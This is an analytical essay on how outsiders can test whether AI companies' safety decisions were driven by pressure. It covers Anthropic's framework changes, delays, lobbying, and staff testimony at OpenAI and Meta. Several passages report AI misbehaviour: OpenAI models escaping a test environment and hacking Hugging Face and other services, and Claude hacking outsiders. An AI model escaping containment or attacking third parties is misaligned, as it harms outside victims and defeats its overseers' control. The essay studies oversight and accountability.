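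| Statements at the time | Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's rhetoric and supposed ideology. | Anthropic named competition and the political climate, but not the Pentagon. |
| Changing reasons | The government first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation, then said its real concern was tampered updates. | The announcement stressed competition, while Kaplan presented the change mainly as a matter of safety. |
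| Conflicting actions | Officials kept negotiating a contract and later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's actual demand two days later. |

The evidence of pretext is much stronger against the government than against Anthropic. The government gave up the central claim in its own risk assessment within weeks. In Anthropic's case, for example, Kaplan's emphasis differs slightly from the announcement's, but he also mentioned competitors, and Anthropic argued throughout that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

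### Why two courts disagreed about the cause

The D.C. Circuit considered the same dispute and found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion. In the majority's view, the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows that in April the court was already calling the refusal the "impetus" for the designation.

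Timing can't separate these two causes, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement. Commentators also disagree about whether the two are legally distinct. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that Anthropic expressed its principles when it refused, but that "the refusal itself is not speech". In contrast, AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* notes that taking its disagreement to the public helped Anthropic's case.

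The government and Judge Lin both tried to separate the causes of the designation by comparing it with earlier years. The government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the penalties came only after it refused the term. Judge Lin noted that the department had accepted the restrictions for two years, and first raised a supply-chain risk after the disagreement became public. Both comparisons have weaknesses. For example, Anthropic had not refused a direct order to remove the restrictions during those earlier years.

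Judge Lin found better evidence in the size of the penalty. If the department had only wanted a supplier that accepted its terms, it could have ended the contract, and Amodei had offered to help. It did not need to bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Likewise, when a company changes a policy more than its stated reason requires, that suggests another reason. Competition could explain why Anthropic gave up an absolute promise to pause, but it would not have explained a decision to permit autonomous weapons if the company had made one at the same time.

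### What carries over to a company

The factors that courts use are mostly common sense about motives, so an outsider can also apply them to a company, but the available evidence is very different. The government had to file its records in court, and officials gave sworn declarations that Judge Lin could compare with their earlier statements. Hegseth and Trump also announced their reasons angrily on social media. A company usually publishes one carefully edited explanation, so finding no incriminating statements from its leaders is much weaker evidence of a proper motive.

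A finding of pretext also has different consequences in court. Courts look for hidden motives because some motives, such as punishing a critic, are illegal. Anthropic could lawfully drop a voluntary pause commitment even if it did so to please the Pentagon or its investors. A reader is deciding how far to believe the company's explanation and what to expect from it next time, so they need less proof than a court would require before imposing a penalty.

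The rule about who must prove what is still worth using. Once an outsider has shown that a pressure probably contributed to a decision, it is reasonable to expect the company to show that it would have made the same decision anyway, since it holds the drafts and meeting records. The case against version 3.0 does not meet the outsider's part of that standard, because the probability that the policy was a response to the Pentagon is only 8 per cent. The suspicion that pressure affected its date comes closer to meeting it.

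Anthropic could address both suspicions with fairly little effort. Its argument about competitors shows that it *could* have dropped the pause commitment without the Pentagon's involvement. A draft from before autumn 2025 that already omitted the commitment would be good evidence that it *would* have done so. A launch schedule from before the ultimatum that listed 24 February would be good evidence that it would have chosen that date anyway.

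## Weighing costly decisions against convenient ones

Companies rarely publish the drafts and schedules that would settle questions about their motives, so outsiders often look at what a company gave up instead. Amodei invited this in his November essay, writing that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Sacrifices are usually better evidence than promises, but companies lose money for many reasons, and some sacrifices earn back what they cost.

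### When a decision is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained how costly signals work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but they can see how much education they have. In Spence's simplest example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group only a half, because the second group finds studying easier.

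Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so studying is worth it. Employers can then tell the groups apart, even if the education taught nobody anything useful.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that delays a model, except that what differs between companies is how much they value safety. A decision separates a company that cares about safety from one that doesn't if

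c − v < g + b < c

Here c is what the decision costs, g is what the company gains from it for reasons unrelated to its reputation (lower legal risk, for example), b is what it gains because people now believe it cares about safety, and v is the value a caring company places on reducing the risk itself. The right-hand inequality means a careless company would lose by making the decision, while the left-hand one means a caring company would still think it worthwhile.

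Suppose delaying a model's release costs a company $300 million, saves it $100 million in legal risk and improves its reputation by an amount worth $150 million. A company that places no value on safety would lose $50 million by delaying, so it releases the model. A company that values the reduction in safety risk at $80 million delays. If the reputational gain were $250 million instead, both companies would delay, and outsiders could not tell from the decision whether either cared about safety. Good conduct becomes weaker evidence of good motives as customers, staff and governments reward it more, even for companies that would have behaved well without the reward.

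Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed such statements in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects both. In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender would like the receiver to choose a number that is too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is less than a quarter, the sender can at least credibly say whether the truth is low or high; otherwise, the receiver should ignore the message.

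Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want similar things. An engineer who warns the chief executive about a security hole is probably worth listening to, because neither wants a break-in. A company that assures a regulator it can be trusted without regulation is much less credible, since a careless company would say the same. Amodei's Nasdaq pledge was cheap talk of this second kind, apart from any legal liability for misleading investors.

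### Listing every decision

Companies choose which sacrifices to talk about, and their critics choose which failures. A fairer test has four steps:

1. Fix a period before looking at the evidence, and list every important decision in it that affected safety, including ones that neither side mentions.
2. Estimate what each decision cost, in revenue, time or political favour.
3. Ask what else the company gained from it, and how much that was worth.
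4. Record the decisions that went the other way, with the same care.

The first step takes the most work but prevents the worst mistake. Suppose a company makes 60 such decisions in a year, and 15 per cent of them favour safety at some expense, for ordinary business reasons. The company could then publish an impressive list of nine even if nobody there cared about safety. An outsider can assemble most of the full list from release dates, incident reports, lobbying disclosures, securities filings and the change logs of safety frameworks.

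The third step also needs discipline, because someone with enough imagination can find a selfish motive for anything. Good publicity, for example, can explain a company's decision to delay only if it was worth roughly as much as the delay cost.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, each listed decisions the company had made. Calvin works for Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. He has also criticised Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which he publicly accused in 2025 of using a subpoena to intimidate Encode. On 19 October he criticised Anthropic's response to the leak of a bill it had drafted, and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei answered at length two days later.

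The table uses the summary of both lists by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The rows do not correspond to each other.

| Amodei: safety decisions that cost Anthropic | Calvin: decisions that cast doubt on its commitment |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, and other state laws | Setting up a team to design its own chips |
| Very strict biological safeguards | Signing deals for $500 billion of computing capacity |
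| Delaying its Mythos models | Having Claude "lead" 26 per cent of AI development tasks |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Dropping unilateral pause commitments in version 3 of its framework |
| Supporting export controls | Adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models |
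| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals |
| Publishing extensive reports on its models | Commenting that "you can't do safety from second place" |
| Giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Circulating a draft bill that would override parts of state law |

Amodei called the first four items on Calvin's list ordinary business that predated the call to pace the frontier. He defended the two frameworks as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them. But he thought his own list far outweighed Calvin's.

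Both men said they were describing roughly the last year. A strict cut-off would change the result by excluding SB 53, which California enacted slightly too early, in September 2025, although some of the other state laws may qualify. Amodei's objection to counting decisions from before the call to pace the frontier would also exclude two items on his own list, the Mythos delay and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, which both came earlier in 2026.

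Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, and these count as part of g in the formula.

### Three decisions that Amodei cited

Constantin reports that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, after building stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

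Anthropic's revenue gives a rough range for the cost. If revenue was spread evenly within each quarter, the company took in about $10.9 billion from February to May. A general release would have added about $0.5 billion in sales if it raised revenue by 5 per cent, and about $2.2 billion if it raised revenue by 20 per cent. These percentages are guesses, and the loss in profit would have been smaller than the loss in sales. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though Mythos did not go on general sale until June, so Anthropic may already have been selling most of its computing capacity. If so, sales of a large new model would have partly replaced sales of existing ones.

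Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. For part of that period it was fighting the Pentagon over whether it was a supply-chain risk, and a major cyberattack by someone using Mythos would have helped the government's case. A careless company might have delayed for that reason alone, though perhaps for one month instead of four. The delay is still among the best evidence on Amodei's list, because it was long and affected the company's best product while rivals were close behind. Records showing whether security staff or the people who manage computing capacity asked for each extension would make this evidence much stronger or much weaker.

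The biological safeguards are a different case, because they put Anthropic at a disadvantage every day. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this against Anthropic when selling their own models. Amodei also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Any sensible AI company would have some biological safeguards, since a link to a biological attack could destroy it. Anthropic's safeguards are therefore evidence of independence only to the extent that they are stricter than a careless company would choose. The evidence on how much stricter they are comes mainly from Amodei, but outsiders could check fairly cheaply by giving several companies' models the same harmless biology questions and comparing how often they refuse. A higher refusal rate could also mean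 that Anthropic's filters are clumsy, so the test should also include dangerous questions.

Refusing Chinese customers certainly cost Anthropic money. Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars in his February statement on the Pentagon dispute. But a careless American company might also have refused them, because doing so keeps Claude away from competitors who could copy its abilities and pleases politicians in both parties. Export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, hold back the same competitors. But supporting them can annoy chip suppliers, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, so the position evidently has drawbacks. These decisions are better evidence of Anthropic's view of China than of whether it would hold back a dangerous model.

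The other entries vary just as much. An essay costs almost nothing to publish. Giving away 5 per cent of the company's stock is very expensive, but it does not by itself make any model safer.

### Three decisions that Calvin cited

A convenient decision is evidence against a company only if a company that cared about safety would have been less likely to make it. Amodei has argued for years that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only from the frontier. A company that sincerely believed this would need enormous computing capacity, and so would a company that cared only about profit. The computing deals are therefore weak evidence about motive, although they matter a great deal as a source of future pressure.

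Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is more informative. It hurt the company's reputation somewhat but freed it from a duty that could have stopped its most important work. Suppose a careless company in Anthropic's position had an 80 per cent chance of dropping the commitment, and a caring company had a 40 per cent chance, because it might think that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone worse. The likelihood ratio is then 2 in favour of carelessness.

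Suppose also that a caring company would have had a 60 per cent chance of delaying Mythos for four months, and a careless one a 25 per cent chance. The delay would then favour caring by a ratio of 2.4. If the two decisions were independent, their combined ratio would be only 1.2, which would hardly change anyone's mind. All four probabilities are invented, but they show how a reader who saw only Amodei's list or only Calvin's could become much too confident.

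Anthropic later walked back its letter to Congress, which blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. That explanation was convenient, because misaligned goals in a model would have given legislators a much better reason to intervene. It could also have been an honest mistake by people who had not finished investigating. The order of events would help distinguish the two. If Anthropic found new evidence and corrected itself before anyone challenged the letter, the correction is a small piece of evidence in its favour, because it went against the company's interests. If Anthropic changed its account only after outsiders objected, we can learn very little from the correction.

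### Anthropic's leaked bill

Lobbying is a decision like any other, although companies often describe it as separate from their safety policies. A company that supports a strict law accepts costly requirements that it can't later waive. A company can also lobby in private for weaker rules than it supports in public.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) had introduced in July. Under both proposals, independent evaluators would assess AI companies for catastrophic risks. Both would also replace state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, but leave child safety laws in place.

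Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the differences weakened the draft in several ways. Evaluators could certify themselves without a licence and would have no federal standards to meet. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to tighten the rules. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

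*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the government could block a model. There would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court and make the case itself.

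The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. He concluded that stopping a dangerous model would probably be harder than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, objected to the rules on evaluators. He predicted that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

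Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer, later reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that the draft put Anthropic's published policy ideas into legal language at the request of congressional offices, and did not include everything the company wanted. He defended a "meaningful standard" for courts because the government could abuse the power to halt a model, but agreed that the standard should not be so high that nobody could ever use the power. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also promised to revise the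 wording on state laws.

This reply is partly persuasive. As Cimino noted, some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves the states free to regulate, so a company's draft can reflect what it thinks will pass instead of what it wants. But two members from opposing parties had already introduced a stronger bill. Mowshowitz also objects that when a company circulates a bill, lawmakers see what it is asking for and will treat that as a starting point for compromise.

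The draft is unusually good evidence because Anthropic did not expect the public to see it. In the earlier formula, b was close to zero, so a wish to look good to outsiders can't explain what Anthropic put in. The draft's weaknesses therefore count against the company, but some of its provisions count in its favour. Hashim found that it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on security, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. A company that cared nothing about safety would have had little reason to make those improvements.

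Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's wish to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. If Anthropic would have accepted a stronger blocking power before the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, political pressure changed its position on safety law, even though no official asked for the change. A reasonable fear of abuse can cause such a shift as easily as greed can. A good test would be to compare the draft with proposals Anthropic made before the dispute.

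Six weeks after the leak, Amodei took a stricter line. He wrote in an essay that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas, a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval. He also wanted the government to be able to block both releases and internal training runs. The criticism may have changed Anthropic's mind, or Amodei may always have held these views while his lobbyists sought something easier to pass. Either way, the essay is weak evidence until Anthropic shows Congress a new text. The revised draft should let states suspend dangerous models and give the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators. If it does neither, the essay should count for little.

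### OpenAI's lobbying and its president's political money

OpenAI has usually asked for lighter state regulation than Anthropic has. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than the later SB 53. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed similar federal or European ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month.

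Political donations have followed the same division. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. It supports candidates who prefer national AI rules to separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

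Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is not a decision by OpenAI, even though he helps run the company and would benefit from lighter rules. Anthropic's gift was a company decision, but it was only 0.4 per cent of that quarter's revenue. The political risk was greater, since Anthropic was openly opposing a well-funded group while the administration disliked state regulation. Critics also suggest a selfish motive, since strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic. That might explain support for expensive testing requirements in general, but it is a poor explanation for supporting SB 53, which mainly affects the largest developers.

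On 30 November, Brockman and Altman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that progress past each new capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). The test for OpenAI, as for Anthropic, is whether the company asks Congress for a law with such a requirement and whether its president keeps funding candidates who would vote against one.

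### The November 2026 training delay and release pause

Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run from November to January is harder to assess than the Mythos delay, because most of its effects are still to come. Deutscher reports that Anthropic plans to support its stated aims of better security and alignment by moving more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and replacing software from other companies with its own, which should make its model weights harder to steal. These measures would cost Anthropic money even if the delay cost it little.

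Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 per cent when it goes on sale, a six-week delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion. The delay could cost more if a rival used the time to win customers who then stayed, or almost nothing if the data centre or the training data would not have been ready until January anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement how much the delay cost, and a training schedule from October would be better evidence than any further explanation.

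Anthropic also gained from the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as the AI safety community was increasingly criticising the company. The shares rose on the news. Both facts suggest that b was large and that c, at least in investors' eyes, was small. By the formula, the delay is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests.

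CA23 (2026) offers another reading in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published the day before the announcement. On this account, Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do alignment research. A pause would then be part of the plan. It would still show that Anthropic cares about alignment, but not that the company will go slowly at other times. CA23 also doubts that Anthropic will have a lead of more than a month when it matters.

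The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed only the training run. Its researchers can keep finding better methods and apply them when training starts.

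Anthropic also made a commitment that sounds smaller but may matter more. It said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect accumulates because the wait applies to every new model, while the training delay happens once. It is still modest because researchers can meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

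Some critics think these numbers make the announcement close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. This may be a fair criticism of the policy, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was independent of commercial pressure. The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures the benefit to the world, not the cost to Anthropic. If a company lost a billion dollars on a delay that achieved very little, the loss would still be evidence that it was willing to pay for what it thought was safety.

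The estimate matters indirectly, because a careless company looking for a gesture would want one that sounded impressive but hardly slowed its research. A one-off delay to pretraining fits that description quite well, and better than the waiting period does. If Anthropic keeps to the waiting period when a rival is ahead, and reports publicly on each model it applied to, that would be better evidence than the six weeks.

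So far, outsiders can measure even less cost from Anthropic's pause on general releases, because a company loses nothing by withholding a model it hasn't finished. The cost begins when Anthropic has a new model ready and customers are asking for it. Anyone assessing the pause should therefore count from that date, which embedded evaluators or a later Risk Report might reveal, rather than from 30 November.

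### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller ones continued.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause. That is probably accurate, which makes the two-week pause weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. A company that cared only about profit would also have stopped to find out why its models were attacking third parties, if only because the next victim might sue. The longer hold on the largest runs is better evidence, since OpenAI could have resumed them after fixing the immediate problem.

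OpenAI's decision to slow the release of its Astra model is a closer match for the Mythos delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI did so because of the model's own abilities, and that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face hack. A White House official confirmed that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, so the evidence doesn't come only from the company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

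However, OpenAI gained considerably in other ways from the Astra decision. Its framework already required it to halt development of a Critical model, and releasing a powerful hacking tool a few weeks after its models had hacked five companies would have invited the government to step in. Anthropic faced similar political risks when it held back Mythos, but it had not just had such an incident. By the same standard, OpenAI's decision deserves some credit, but somewhat less than the Mythos delay.

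OpenAI's new safeguards are also an ongoing burden. TechSpot reports that staff must pause an activity if they can't rule out a breach within 30 minutes of an alert, and that Altman warned the safeguards would use a meaningful amount of computing capacity. If OpenAI still accepts that burden after public attention has moved on, that will be better evidence of independence than the original pause.

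A further delay followed in November. Deutscher reports that Altman and Brockman, in a post published a few hours after Amodei's essay, wrote that OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model. If Anthropic knew beforehand that its closest rival was also slowing down, its own delay put much less of its lead at risk. If OpenAI decided only after reading the essay, Anthropic's example may have caused the delay, which is how Amodei says his strategy should work. Staff at both companies would know when each company changed its training schedule, and those dates would distinguish the two cases.

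## Using evidence from staff and internal documents

Only people inside OpenAI and Anthropic know which company changed its training schedule first, and only insiders can answer most questions about motive. Dates and costs usually fit several explanations. Internal drafts, minutes and messages record the reasons people gave one another at the time, often before anyone had thought about how the decision would look.

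Staff accounts and internal documents are evidence of pressure if they show that the people making a decision had a particular gain or loss in mind. They show that pressure changed the decision only if they also show what those people would otherwise have done. Sometimes they show only that a colleague disagreed.

Suppose a February schedule gives a new model six weeks of testing. In March the head of sales writes that a client bank will leave if it has to wait, and an April schedule allows only four weeks. The sales message alone shows pressure, but together with the two schedules it is good evidence that the pressure changed the decision. An engineer's complaint that four weeks was too short would, on its own, show only disagreement.

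### Ranking the sources

The table ranks inside sources by how hard they are to stage, starting with the hardest.

| Source | What makes it hard to stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Documents produced in court | Staff usually wrote them before the lawsuit, and the company had to hand them over | Each side's lawyers choose what to quote |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and opposing lawyers ask questions | Witnesses forget, or reinterpret what they remember |
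| Named current staff | Colleagues can contradict them, and criticism may cost them their jobs | They may be defending their employer or their own work |
| Resignation statements | The writer has given up a job and perhaps some stock | The writer chooses the wording and the moment, and may join a rival |
| Anonymous accounts | Very little, unless a reporter has seen documents | Readers can't judge what the source knows or wants |

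This order is only a starting point. Executives who expect a lawsuit can write emails with a judge in mind, and a leaked document that the company confirms is genuine may be stronger evidence than testimony. The denial that version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework had anything to do with the Pentagon came partly from an unnamed source, so it ranks near the bottom of the order.

### Musk v. OpenAI

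Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required lawyers to make admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each day, so outsiders could check quotations against the full documents.

In September 2017 Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. The entry shows that Brockman had personal gain in mind while discussing who would control the organisation. It is weak evidence about any safety framework, because OpenAI published its first one six years later.

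Testimony about a safety review is more relevant. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Dupré (2026) reports Mira Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said "no".

The same allegation seems to appear in two other places, which could make it look better supported than it is. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included it in a 52-page memo to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in 2023. But in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati. He had not asked the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the board.

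At trial, David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, testified that directors should not tolerate a release without a safety review. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000 and asked him to assume that such a release had happened. His testimony therefore doesn't corroborate Murati's account, and an assessor should count that account only once. If the account is accurate, Altman misled a colleague about a safety procedure. It doesn't establish why he did so, and commercial haste is only a guess.

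Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. It then dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony dates both closures to the end of 2024, although OpenAI had broken up Superalignment that May. The closures are consistent with commercial pressure, but her testimony doesn't show why the company made them.

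Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, said that the company's nonprofit structure was meant to "resist pressure from investors" but relied on management to keep the board informed. She and her colleagues came to doubt what Sam Altman, the chief executive, told them. If she is right, a chief executive could weaken the board's independence without changing its formal powers.

OpenAI has argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his company xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

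OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle any of this, including whether Murati was wrong. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury reached its finding after two hours on 18 May 2026, and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

### Meta's chatbots and minors

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms. In January 2026, Reuters reported on internal messages filed in that case about Meta's AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities. Child safety staff had warned in early 2024 against romantic chatbots that appeared to be under 18. In another message, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" to turn the chatbots off, and that managers had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision.

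These messages are more informative than most resignation letters because they connect a specific safeguard to the person who reportedly rejected it. They show disagreement and a failed recommendation. They are weaker evidence of commercial pressure, since one meeting summary recorded Zuckerberg's reasons as choice and "non-censorship". Testing whether those reasons were pretexts would require minutes of discussions about user numbers or a rival's chatbots.

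Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and pointed out that the same records showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. That is a fair reason to read all the records, although it doesn't explain why he rejected the parental controls.

### Holden Karnofsky's account of the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with its safety framework as his main job, and led the rewrite that produced version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he first pushed for the change in February 2025. The Pentagon did not demand that Anthropic remove its usage restrictions until that autumn.

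Karnofsky's account helps to answer whether version 3.0 was a response to the Pentagon, which the release date could not settle. The earlier calculation left an 8 per cent probability that it was. Suppose there was a 25 per cent chance that he would give this history if version 3.0 was a response, and a 75 per cent chance if it wasn't. The probability then falls to about 3 per cent. His account is much weaker evidence against the suspicion that the dispute affected the release date, because on that theory Anthropic had already written the text.

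Karnofsky reveals more about commercial pressure. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next capability thresholds within two years. Under the old framework, the company would then have had to pause or slow down unless it had safeguards that he thought it couldn't put in place in that time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

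This is direct evidence of pressure on how Anthropic applied its policy, though he denies that the pressure changed any decision. His admission deserves more weight than his denial because it was less convenient for him and his employer. An evaluator could test the denial against records of the capability assessments, including early drafts of their conclusions.

Karnofsky says the rewrite was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws. Anthropic's main stated reason was competition, though GovAI notes that the company also cited the incentive to avoid declaring thresholds. Karnofsky considers both accounts honest, and they overlap. Staff had a reason to avoid declaring a threshold largely because a pause would have hurt Anthropic while its rivals carried on. So by the counterfactual definition, even a rewrite to remove that incentive depended partly on competition.

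His essay also gives evidence in the framework's favour. When colleagues discussed exempting someone from the weapons filters, or changing how the filters worked, people often objected that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. In those discussions, having to publish the report seems to have made it harder to weaken a safeguard quietly.

Karnofsky was defending his own work, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that readers were ignoring the money he stood to gain from a share offering.

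Another commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, so his own knowledge of this is limited. Emails or recruitment messages from 2023 would be better evidence of what staff told people at the time.

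### Resignations and current staff

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing capacity. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the capacity it had secured by July 2023, so outsiders had a specific commitment to check.

Leike's statement shows pressure and points to a decision that may have changed because of it. Allocation records could show whether OpenAI refused his team's requests in order to serve its products. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so he had a stake in how the two companies compared. But Altman did not dispute the criticism, and agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

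Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. In his public letter he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Anthropic thanked him for his work and told reporters that he had not been its head of safety.

Sharma's letter described pressure only in very general terms and gave no evidence about a particular decision. He also wrote about his own difficulty in living by his values. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment 15 days after the letter, but he did not mention the framework, so the timing alone does not show that he was protesting version 3.0.

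Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post he wrote: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first".

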